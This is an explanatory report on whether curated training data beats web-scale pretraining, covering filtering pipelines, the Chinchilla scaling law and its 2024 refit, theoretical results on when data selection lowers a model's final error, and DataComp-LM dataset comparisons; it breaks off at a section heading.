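# Curated training data versus web-scale pretraining: what the evidence shows about data quality and the limits of model performance

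## Training data, quality and three meanings of a performance ceiling

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It learns nearly everything it can do from text that people wrote, most of which comes from the public web. Developers can train on web text roughly as they find it, or they can select and weight their training text, which researchers call data curation. For example, they might remove spam, keep pages that resemble an encyclopedia, or give books more weight than comment threads. Researchers mostly agree that some curation helps, but they disagree about how much, and about whether poor text sets a limit that more computing power cannot overcome.

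### Pretraining and post-training

Training begins with pretraining. A program splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and feeds them to the model, which assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the actual next token would have received a slightly higher probability. Because nobody has to label the text, this method can use trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and so may well respond to a question with more questions.

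Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using far less text and taking more care over each item. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, then on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

The Allen Institute for AI has published this whole sequence, including the data, for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. The model was then trained on 100 billion tokens in a "midtraining" stage heavy with mathematics, code and question-answering, and on another 100 billion in a stage built around long documents. Post-training took about nine of the project's 56 days. In such a recipe, most of the text comes from the web and the hand-picked material comes late, so a "web"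 model and a "curated" model usually differ in how much of each kind of data they use and when.

### From web page to training text

The usual raw material is an archive kept by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. About once a month it publishes a new crawl of the public web, free to download, and the collection now exceeds 10 petabytes. The October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl says that filtered versions of its data supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used such data. The archive is itself a selection of the web, because the crawler favours sites near the centre of the web's link structure and skips pages whose owners have opted out of crawling.

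Text makes up only a small part of a raw web page. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed raw pages and 5.84 of extracted plain text, about 7% as much. The extracted text still contains menus and boilerplate, so many developers run their own extraction software on the raw pages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, describes a typical sequence of steps after extraction. A small program confirms the language, and hand-written rules remove pages that look wrong. A further check catches Turkish boilerplate, and another step masks personal information. A quality classifier then scores what remains, and the last step removes near-duplicates.

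The rules are crude and take little compute to run. Most derive from those DeepMind wrote for its model Gopher. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the Gopher rules test a document's length, repetitiveness and proportion of symbols.

Removing duplicates is harder, because comparing every pair among billions of pages is impractical. The common method, MinHash, breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes a short numerical fingerprint from them. *MoganBert-TR* uses 14 groups of eight numbers and counts two pages as duplicates if they agree on all eight numbers in any group. If the pages share a fraction s of their distinct runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. Pages that share half their runs match about 5% of the time, those that share three quarters about 77%, and those that share nine tenths almost always. Some developers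 also delete repeated passages inside otherwise different documents, as the *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes.

A quality classifier is a small model that learns to distinguish a reference set of good documents from a set of bad ones, and then scores all other documents. The developer decides how much to discard based on those scores. The classifier in *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) discards only about 3% of the English text it scores.

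The last step is weighting, which can change the training data as much as filtering does. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, drew 45% of their training text from a filtered web collection and 30% from books. They trained their model, Chinchilla, on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only about a fifth of a much larger news archive. The Olmo 3 team built a 6-trillion-token mix from 9 trillion cleaned tokens, repeating documents that scored well.

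### Loss, compute and the scaling law

Progress in pretraining shows up as falling loss. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a test text. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Bits per byte expresses the same error relative to the text's length in bytes, so it can be used to compare models that split text into tokens differently.

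A loss figure means little unless we know which text it was measured on. Chinchilla, for example, scored 0.34 bits per byte on program code from GitHub and 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems, because the code was more predictable.

Compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

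Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed budget between N and D. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with a formula (the paper writes α and β for the exponents):

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

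Gopher and Chinchilla are useful to compare because they were trained with about the same amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Model and constants | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, constants of 2022 | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, constants of 2022 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
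| Chinchilla, constants refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

A difference of about 0.06 can accompany a sizable gap in test scores. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues corrected the 2022 constants by recovering 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitting the curve. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had added to the error. The new fit, unlike the original, agrees with the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used in practice, about 20 tokens per parameter. The correction also matters for curation because, at Chinchilla's scale, the data term is less than half as large as the first fit implied, which leaves less loss for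 more tokens to remove.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed budget. Developers now train small models for much longer because small models are cheap to run. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. Training for this long uses up good text quickly, so the supply of text and the drawbacks of repeating it start to matter.

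Better data might change more than one term in the formula. If curation makes every token worth two ordinary ones, the effect is the same as shrinking B by 18%, using the 2022 constants for simplicity. The loss then falls by 0.095 for a model trained on 20 billion tokens, by 0.029 at 1.4 trillion and by 0.015 at 14 trillion. The advantage keeps shrinking as the training data grows, but never reaches zero. A larger exponent b would make each added token count for more, though the data term would still approach zero. Curation might also reduce A if a small model no longer wastes capacity on memorising junk, but the formula can't be used to predict whether that happens.

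Lowering the floor would be worth more, because that gain persists at every scale. But the floor, E, varies with the text on which loss is measured, and Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss on the same kind of text that they trained on. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the law on C4, a filtered web dataset, and its figures imply an E of about 1.87. C4's text may just be harder to predict, so this figure doesn't show that C4 makes worse models. A fair comparison of two training sets uses the same target, meaning the text or task on which the models are finally judged. Any mismatch between the training text and the target then raises the floor.

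There is some direct evidence that data quality affects the scaling law. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower with better data, as a smaller data term would produce. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly expected larger datasets to be "only beneficial when the data is high-quality", but they labelled this speculation and did not test it.

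### Four senses of quality

Arguments about "quality data" often go wrong because the word covers at least four properties.

Clean text is free of navigation menus, spam, garbled characters and excessive repetition. Simple rules can test for these problems, and few people argue for keeping text that has them.

A quality classifier measures how closely a document resembles a reference set. Its score effectively estimates how much more common that type of document is in the reference set than on the web as a whole, so whoever picks the reference set decides what counts as quality.

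Measured usefulness is found by training models on rival datasets and comparing their performance on the target. It is the most persuasive sense of quality, but it also takes the most computation, so developers run the trials on small models. Ettinger and colleagues used models of up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Models that small tend to score no better than chance on mathematics, coding and multiple-choice tests, so the team instead measured how many bits per byte were needed to encode the correct answers. The choice of dataset therefore depends on a proxy, and it also depends on the target. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 54.7 on a group of mathematics tests, against 39.6 for Marin 8B, another fully open model, but 72.5 against Marin's 75.9 on general question-answering. The two models differ in more than their data, but a single ranking of their training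 sets would be hard to defend.

Quality can also mean correctness, or expertise, in the sense that the writer knew the subject. No step in the Turkish pipeline checks facts. Its filters could accept a fluent, well-edited page of bad medical advice and reject a specialist's terse, misspelled forum reply.

### Three senses of ceiling

"Ceiling" is also ambiguous. Its most practical meaning is the lowest loss or highest score that anyone can reach with a given number of FLOP. Nearly all published comparisons measure this.

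A stricter meaning is the endpoint, the best performance a dataset allows when model size and training time no longer limit it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, call an improvement in the endpoint "advancement" and reaching the same performance with less data "acceleration". Curation can do both, and a comparison at one budget cannot distinguish them. Researchers cannot observe endpoints directly, so they extrapolate them from fitted curves, which can be unreliable. In the Chinchilla case, refitting much the same runs changed the estimate of E by about 0.12, twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

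The last meaning is the skill of the people who wrote the text, which the scaling law does not include. A model whose loss had fallen to E would predict human writing as well as anything can, mistakes included. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example), thinks this is a fundamental defect. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview of September 2025, Patel suggested that language models build a model of the world, and Sutton replied that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel countered that reward-based training on top of a language model had produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system can have the goal of finding a proof. The exchange is compatible with a narrower claim, that the writers' skill limits a model that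 only imitates them but is less of a limit where a program can check the answer.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

The case against careful data selection usually draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then the system stops improving, and a general method that uses more computation overtakes it. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who specialized in chess knowledge. The same happened in Go two decades later, and in speech recognition statistical methods displaced systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

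Applied to training data, the argument is that a filter encodes its maker's opinion of good text. That opinion stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, so a model big enough to sort good text from bad by itself should eventually do better when trained on everything. This extends the essay by analogy, since it never mentions filtering, and Sutton does not clearly favor unfiltered web text. In the 2025 interview he called it an open question whether language models illustrate the lesson at all, because they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, whether those models were trained on filtered or unfiltered text. OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson’s Bitter Lesson* objects that imitation saves an enormous amount of computation, and that without it systems would have to relearn from scratch what evolution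 and culture have already worked out.

Anna Rogers defends the opposite position, that the data decides how good a model is. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rogers (2026) contrasts text with games. A chess program can generate any number of games, all equally informative, but text has to come from people, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers concludes that scale has made models more dependent on human knowledge, and that better models will need better knowledge as well as better engineering. Machine-written text does not remove this dependence, Rogers argues, because it can multiply examples of a format, such as a summary, but cannot supply the facts. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* argues more bluntly that the bitter lesson itself depends on high-quality data.

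Rogers is wary of filters, however. Rogers sees tuning the training mix until benchmark scores rise as a new form of writing rules by hand, which covers the common cases but misses a long tail of rare ones that nobody has identified. The argument supports paying people for good writing more than it supports any particular classifier.

Curation also doesn't have to rely on fixed rules written by people. *Blu-WERP* reports that the developers of Nemotron-CC, a large web dataset, stopped applying the traditional hand-written filters to pages that a learned classifier had already selected. This kept more text without reducing performance. The result fits Sutton's pattern and suggests that selection, too, can improve with compute. Researchers still disagree about which term of the scaling law selection affects. If selection only shrinks B, a developer with enough compute and fresh text can make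 up for not selecting, but no amount of either will do so if selection lowers the floor for the target.

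## Theoretical models of when data selection improves the final result

For very simple models, mathematics can settle whether selection lowers the floor or only gets a model there sooner. Wang and colleagues define the two effects, advancement and acceleration, exactly. Let $\mathcal{E}_\alpha(w)$ be the error on the target when a model trains on α examples per parameter and a policy w decides which examples those are. The policy's endpoint is the limit as the data grows without bound:

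$$\mathcal{E}_\infty(w)=\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\mathcal{E}_\alpha(w)$$

Advancement lowers this limit below that of an uncurated baseline. Acceleration on its own is temporary, because with enough data the baseline catches up.

### A model simple enough to solve

The proofs use a "teacher-student" model, a standard tool of statistical physics. Each example is a list of N random numbers. A fixed rule, the teacher, labels it +1 or −1 depending on which side of a plane it falls. Training then fits a second plane, the student, to the labelled examples. The student's error rate is the angle between the two planes divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees means 10% error. When N is large, researchers can calculate the error for any amount of data from a small set of equations, without training a model.

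Wang and colleagues study data mixing by training one student model on two domains, each labeled by a different teacher. They make one domain harder by adding variation unrelated to the label. When data is scarce, taking more examples from the harder domain helps because its rule takes longer to learn. This gain disappears as the amount of data grows, and in the limit the best training mix matches the target mix, however hard either domain is.

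In the selection model, all examples come from one pool, but the student is tested against a target rule that differs from the teacher by an angle φ. The selection policy favours examples near the target's boundary and penalises those whose labels conflict with the target. If φ is zero, no amount of pruning beats keeping everything. If φ is positive, a student trained on the whole pool ends up aligned with the teacher, and its error settles at φ/π no matter how much data it has. Dropping every conflicting example lets the student settle halfway between teacher and target, with an error of φ/(2π). At an angle of 18 degrees, this cuts the final error from 10% to 5%.

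The remaining 5% persists because the filter only removes examples and never corrects labels, so the examples it keeps are consistent with both rules. If the policy lets some of the conflicting examples near the boundary back in, the gain is lost and the endpoint returns to φ/π, because this kind of student has to fit every label in its training set.

### Why selection cannot improve on a pool that matches the target

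The impossibility result needs no perceptron (the single-plane classifier above) and almost no mathematics. With unlimited data, training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the pool. If the pool has the same distribution as the target, that average is the target loss. Training on everything therefore already finds the lowest target loss the model can reach:

$$L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{all}})=\min_{\theta}L_{\text{target}}(\theta)\le L_{\text{target}}(\theta_{\text{selected}})$$

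Training on a selected subset leads to some other setting of the same parameters, whose loss can equal the minimum but can't be lower. The argument holds for any model size and any selection method. It assumes that training reaches the true minimum, that the supply of text is unlimited, and that the target uses the same loss as training.

Data selection can improve the final result only if the baseline's training data doesn't match the target and an available selection policy can reduce that mismatch.

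### The delta diagnostic and its tests

Nobody can observe the mismatch between two distributions of text directly. Wang and colleagues propose a proxy, Δ, which they compute from an ordinary uncurated run before spending anything on curation. In the simplest case it is

$$\Delta=\left|\left(L_{\text{target}}-L_{\text{train}}\right)_{\text{baseline}}-\left(L_{\text{target}}-L_{\text{train}}\right)_{\text{reference}}\right|$$

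If the baseline's training data resembles the target, the baseline should predict both about equally well. Because some text is harder to predict than other text, the formula subtracts the difference between the two losses for a reference model that never trained on the baseline's data. With several domains, Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. Memorisation of repeated text also raises Δ, because the training loss is measured on text the baseline has already trained on.

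The team treats Δ as a warning of a real gap when it is more than three standard deviations above its average in runs with no gap. Setting that threshold took five baseline runs for mixing and three for selection, so the diagnostic requires more compute than a single run. In runs with no gap, Δ varied between 0.003 and 0.076 during training, so a reading is meaningful only when compared with a no-gap reading from the same stage. A value near zero does not prove that the distributions match, because different distributions can produce similar losses.

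The mixing experiments used SlimPajama, a cleaned collection drawn from seven sources: ArXiv, books, the web dataset C4, Common Crawl, GitHub, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia. The baseline used equal amounts from each source, while five automated methods chose other proportions. One of these methods, TANDEM, was also tested at the larger model size. The figures are perplexities, so lower is better.

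| Target and data | Δ | 160M, equal mix | 160M, TANDEM | 1.1B, equal mix | 1.1B, TANDEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven sources, ample data | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66 | 17.16 | 17.05 |
| Common Crawl, held out of training | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.24 | 40.03 | 34.72 |
| All seven sources, only 300M tokens available | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02 | 28.14 | 25.85 |

With no gap between training and test data, the five methods finished between 19.66 and 20.17, about level with the equal mix given the variation between runs. One of them, RegMix, led by 3.5 points partway through training but lost the whole lead by the end, as would happen if selection only sped up training. When Common Crawl was excluded from training and used as the test set, all five methods finished between 40.2 and 41.1, against 49.19 for the equal mix. Related text from C4 was available to substitute for the missing source.

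Models with similar average scores can perform very differently on individual domains. In the no-gap setting, the DoGE method lowered perplexity on C4 from 49.67 to 42.42 but raised it on GitHub code from 5.16 to 6.70. A developer who cares more about web prose than code would consider this an improvement, but would in effect be judging the model against a different target.

To test selection, the team continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from a dataset called OpenWebMath. Each method kept 60% of the pool. When the target was more OpenWebMath text, the full pool gave an average score of 17.21 across eight tests, a random 60% gave 16.38, and the best selection method, BLADE, gave 17.54. When the team changed only the target, to a mix of two collections of worked mathematics problems, BLADE reached 31.31 and RHO-1, another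 method that compares candidates with the target, reached 27.06. Three methods that ignore the target stayed below 15. The team also blended the OpenWebMath and worked-problem targets in varying proportions, and BLADE's gain over the full pool rose steadily with Δ, from 0.3 points to 14.1.

These experiments support the claim that gains fade without a gap more strongly than the claim that gains persist with one. Every mixing run lasted 40,000 steps of about 16,000 tokens, or 0.66 billion tokens. That is roughly 4 tokens per parameter for the 160-million-parameter model and 0.6 for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, while the compute-optimal ratio is about 20, so even the largest tested budget is far short of a full training run. TANDEM's advantage on held-out Common Crawl, converted from perplexity to loss, was 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger. This difference could mean that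 larger models benefit less from TANDEM, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The 300-million-token case fits the theory least well. The gap there comes from overfitting to repeated text, so curation is making up for a shortage of data. Fresh text from the same sources would also close the gap. TANDEM and BLADE, the strongest methods in most of these tests, come from the same research group as the theory, which matters a little. An independent group should try to replicate the near-doubling of test scores from dropping 40% of the tokens.

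### Pruning that beats the power law

The impossibility result seems to conflict with *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), which showed that pruning can make error fall exponentially with the size of the training set. Under an ordinary power law, error falls so slowly that getting from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data.

Their model is also a perceptron with a teacher. A briefly trained "probe" classifier scores every example by its margin, the distance from the probe's boundary. Examples with small margins are hard, and those with large margins are easy. The experimenter keeps the hardest fraction f and trains a new classifier on it. With randomly chosen data, error falls in proportion to 1/n, because most new examples lie far from the boundary and repeat information from earlier ones. Examples close to the boundary keep adding information about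 its exact position.

The exponential improvement is measured against the number of examples trained on. For any fixed f, error at first drops exponentially and then returns to the same 1/n law, leaving what Sorscher and colleagues call "no asymptotic advantage". Staying on the exponential curve requires collecting and scoring an ever larger pool of examples and discarding an ever larger share of it. Teacher and target are also identical in this model, so error tends to zero with or without pruning. In the terms of Wang and colleagues, this is pure acceleration, and the two papers agree.

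Keeping hard examples can also make the result worse. According to the theory, when data is scarce it is better to keep the easy examples, because they show roughly where the boundary is, while a small set of hard ones can lead to overfitting. Sorscher and colleagues found that the better choice also depended on the amount of data in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

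The scores also have to be accurate. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off, and so misclassifies about 6% of examples, then with plentiful data there is no benefit to keeping less than 24% of the pool. At 20 degrees, or 11% error, the limit is 46%, and the exponential curve becomes a power law. In practice, most of the scoring methods tested on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, performed poorly. With the best ones, about 20% of the images could be dropped without losing accuracy. ImageNet's makers had already removed many uninformative pictures, which may have left less to prune.

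Later work has narrowed the claim in some ways and strengthened it in others. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by score generally fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less, the range where the exponential gains were supposed to appear. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) shows that, for one broad class of training procedures, keeping only the hardest examples is the best policy when data is abundant. The best number to keep is 2N, however large the pool grows. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) adds that a selection algorithm with limited validation data may be unable to find a small subset that trains an accurate model, even if the pool contains one.

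Sorscher and colleagues experimented only on images. In the OpenWebMath tests, EL2N, the error-based difficulty score they had used on CIFAR-10, did worse on mathematical text than random selection (14.94 against 16.38).

### Wrong labels, and the choice between hard and easy examples

Sorscher's model assumes that every label is correct. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) drops that assumption and uses three labeling rules. The first is the true rule. The second, the generator, labels the training data and may be wrong. The third, the pruner, is used to select which examples to keep, either by difficulty alone or by both difficulty and whether the example's label matches the pruner's. The angles between the three rules determine the test error.

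The main theorem applies when the fraction of data kept is fixed, the amount of data grows without limit, and the pruner is excellent. Under these conditions, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the generator is also excellent, while keeping the easiest gives the lowest error if the generator is poor. Easy examples work better in the second case because a slightly tilted labelling rule is wrong only in the wedge between its plane and the true one, and examples far from the true boundary mostly lie outside that wedge.

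A simulation then compared scarce with abundant data, and accurate with inaccurate labels. Training on just the hard examples beat training on everything only when data was abundant and the labels were accurate. The simulation did not test selecting easy examples, so it does not show how much that would help when labels are inaccurate. Some of the benefit of discarding easy examples may also come from the training loss. Dohmatob and colleagues fit yes-or-no labels with squared error, which penalises correct answers that are too confident, making easy examples mildly harmful. Wang's team used a loss suited to classification and found no benefit from pruning when the labels matched the target.

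An appendix covers models that predict numbers instead of classes. With no random noise and a pruner that ignores labels, the final error equals the squared distance between the generator's rule and the truth, whatever fixed fraction of the data the pruner keeps. Pruning can lower the error further only if the kept set shrinks below one example per parameter, and only for certain arrangements of the three rules. If the generator's rule is correct, the distance is zero and pruning cannot improve the result. This also supports the conclusion that selection changes the final error only when something in the training data disagrees with the target.

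To test the theory on images, the team had a classifier label ImageNet pictures and select which to keep for training. Keeping easy examples worked better when the classifier had learned from only 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. In the latter case, the result came close to training on the true labels. In another test, the team repeatedly retrained a classifier on its own labels. Performance declined when the classifier used all the examples it had labeled, an effect known as model collapse, but held steady when it used only hard examples that passed a validity check. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) reports a related effect with noisy data, where discarding the examples that a first classifier got wrong and training again on the rest improved accuracy.

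The theory applies more loosely to language models. Dohmatob and colleagues point to published results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, where training on 1,000 selected examples produced a score of 56.7% and training on 114,000 produced 50.2%. On the hardest AIME questions, more data helped instead, with scores of 28.4% from 1,000 examples and 64.9% from a million. They explain the difference by treating the base model as a strong generator for most questions and a weak one for the hardest. This explanation is plausible, but they measured no angle for any language model. Scores on the hardest questions also fell from 52.1% at 10,000 examples to 47.9% at 114,000, so the datasets differed in more than size.

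### When cleaning removes information

Cleaning can also mean replacing several conflicting labels with one agreed label. For most image datasets, several people labelled each picture and the publisher kept the majority answer. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on the majority vote with training on every individual label.

Cheng and colleagues model a dataset in which m people label each example. All of them apply the same underlying rule but make random errors, which are more common near the boundary. If the trained model can represent those errors correctly, the variance of its estimated boundary falls as 1/m with all labels and as 1/√m with majority votes. Ignoring constants, 25 labellers reduce the variance by a factor of about 25 with all labels and 5 with majority votes. The majority vote on a clear case is almost always the same, so only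 examples that split the labellers nearly evenly still help locate the boundary, and the share of such examples shrinks as 1/√m. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no method using only majority votes can reduce the variance at a faster rate than 1/√m.

A model trained on majority votes estimates how often the majority is right. The majority is right more often than any one person, so the model becomes overconfident by a factor that grows as √m, where m is the number of labels per example. With unlimited examples, training on majority votes and training on individual labels both find the correct boundary, so for classification, cleaning labels by voting only slows learning. But the model's probabilities stay less accurate than if it had trained on the individual labels, however many examples it sees.

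Majority voting overtakes the method that uses every label when the model cannot represent the noise, for example because it treats labellers of differing reliability as identical. As labellers are added, the method that uses every label then levels off, while majority voting keeps improving at its slower rate. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) gives further evidence that cleaning makes training more robust and that uncleaned labels have basic limits.

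The experiments are small. On 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, each with 39 labels, using every label gave lower error and better-calibrated probabilities. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with about 50 labels each, using every label made little difference overall, because the labellers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. It did help on the 441 images where at most 90% of the labellers agreed. Larger tests are difficult because dataset publishers rarely keep the individual labels, and the creators of ImageNet no longer have theirs.

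### What each result requires of web text

The no-gap theorem applies to web text when the target is more of the same web text, such as a held-out slice of the same crawl. In that case, no filter can lower the final loss. But the theorem rarely rules out improvement on the targets developers care about, such as exam questions, programming tasks and requests to an assistant, because these are not a random sample of the web.

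Whether data selection improves the final result depends partly on the model's capacity. In the two-domain theory, a single plane has to compromise between two teachers, so the data mix matters even with unlimited data. A language model large enough to distinguish a forum post from a textbook page can fit both, and its best predictions for textbooks are then nearly the same under any mix that includes some textbooks. Irrelevant text would waste computing time but otherwise do such a model little harm. Capacity helps less with false text. If two pages share a topic and a style but contradict each other, the text contains nothing to indicate which is true, and removing the false page changes the best prediction.

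Keeping the hardest examples helps only when the labels are accurate and the measure of difficulty is reliable. In pretraining, the label is the next token, and a page can be hard to predict because it is informative or because it is garbled. If the difficulty score doesn't separate these cases, selection will keep garbled pages. The theorems on hard examples are therefore more useful for pruning cleaned text than for filtering raw web text.

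Dohmatob's results for poor labels require a pruner that is closer to the truth than the people who wrote the text. Programs that run code or check a mathematical answer can meet that condition. A classifier that scores style is more like the pruner that ignores labels, which left the final error unchanged at any fixed fraction kept. The classifier would do better than that pruner to the extent that carefully written text is also correct, but the theory doesn't cover how often it is.

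The case against cleaning fits language models fairly well in one respect, since they learn by assigning probabilities and the web often holds many answers to the same question. Keeping the disagreement helps if the model is meant to reproduce the range of things people would write. But the theory assumes that each answer is an independent judgement, and copies of the same page are not, so removing duplicates is consistent with it. It also assumes that each labeller is right more often than wrong. Where most pages repeat the same mistake, a model will reproduce it whether it is trained on every answer or only on the majority answer.

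## Experiments that compare datasets at a fixed training budget

The theory predicts when selection should help, but not how much it would help a real language model. To measure this, researchers train the same model on different datasets, using the same number of tokens each time, and compare the results.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DataComp-LM* that earlier comparisons of datasets often used models that also differed in architecture, compute or training settings, so nobody could tell what had raised the scores. Their benchmark, DCLM, keeps everything except the data the same. An entrant supplies a dataset, standard code trains a standard model on it, and the model is scored on 53 tests. Researchers who compare architectures need to keep the data the same instead. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of an addition to the usual model design, trained all 64 of its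 models on one dataset, because switching between good public datasets can change an average score by 7 points, which is more than the new design changed it.

Comparing datasets at a fixed training budget measures how efficiently models learn from each one at that budget, but can't show how well the models would eventually perform. The better dataset's lead may shrink with further training, as RegMix's did, or reverse once the model has used all of that dataset's text and has to repeat it.

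DCLM has five sizes of training run, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. The largest uses about 550 times as much compute as the smallest. Li and colleagues tested ten curation methods at several sizes to check whether results from small runs predict results from large ones. Scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion.

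That is good evidence that the ranking holds for a larger model. It is weaker evidence about longer training, because every run in the check used about 20 tokens per parameter. At each model size, entrants also select from a pool about 57 times as large as the training run, so they can discard 98% of it without repeating a document. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, would need a pool of about 855 trillion to discard the same share. DCLM's full pool, which covers all of Common Crawl before 2023, holds 240 trillion. The benchmark therefore favours strict filters more than a very long training run would.

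### Filtered web text overtakes hand-assembled collections

Early open datasets often combined a web crawl with hand-picked sources such as Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues (2023) built RefinedWeb from Common Crawl alone, extracting the text themselves and cleaning it with the usual rules and duplicate removal. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) calls RefinedWeb an important step because it showed that filtered web text could outperform selected high-quality sources.

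Li and colleagues retested RefinedWeb under their own fixed recipe, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. RefinedWeb beat three other public datasets, C4, RedPajama and Dolma, on both of the study's average scores, even though RedPajama and Dolma include Wikipedia and similar sources.

Some of that advantage probably came from text extraction. The other three datasets start from the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. When Li's team varied only this step, running dedicated extraction software on the raw pages raised their main score, CORE, by at least 2.5 points. CORE averages 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The comparison therefore shows that adding Wikipedia did not make up for poorer handling of everything else, not that Wikipedia is useless. Hugging Face, the company behind the FineWeb datasets, also found the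 supplied text unsatisfactory, but warns that extraction is among the most expensive steps and that a team with little money could reasonably skip it.

FineWeb, released in 2024, was made by filtering a much larger crawl with rules and removing duplicates, which left 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the 1.3 trillion of these that score highest for educational value, in a rating based on a language model's judgement. In the comparison that Messmer and colleagues cite, a model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu performed about as well as one trained on 350 billion tokens without this filter, using about a ninth of the training compute. When the number of tokens was equal, the model trained on the filtered set performed much better.

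### What DataComp-LM found

Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments to find out which curation steps matter. Their two methods of removing duplicates scored within 0.2 CORE points of each other, but the choice of quality filter mattered far more. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens, changing only the details of the filter raised MMLU accuracy from 35% to 44%. Guessing scores 25% on this four-option test, so the best filter nearly doubled the margin over chance.

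A fastText classifier, which looks only at words and pairs of adjacent words, performed best, though it was one of the simplest filters in the trial. Its reference set combined example instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. It outperformed methods that asked a language model whether each page was helpful. Human ratings of quality were poor predictors of which text was useful for training.

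The final dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the pool. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it for 2.6 trillion tokens scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much compute, scored 66%, and the two models had about the same average score across all 53 tests. These models differ in more than their data, so the contrast between 35% and 44% is cleaner evidence. The Llama 3 comparison does show that the approach still worked at about 370 tokens per parameter, far above the ratio in the benchmark's own runs.

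### Attempts to keep more of the web

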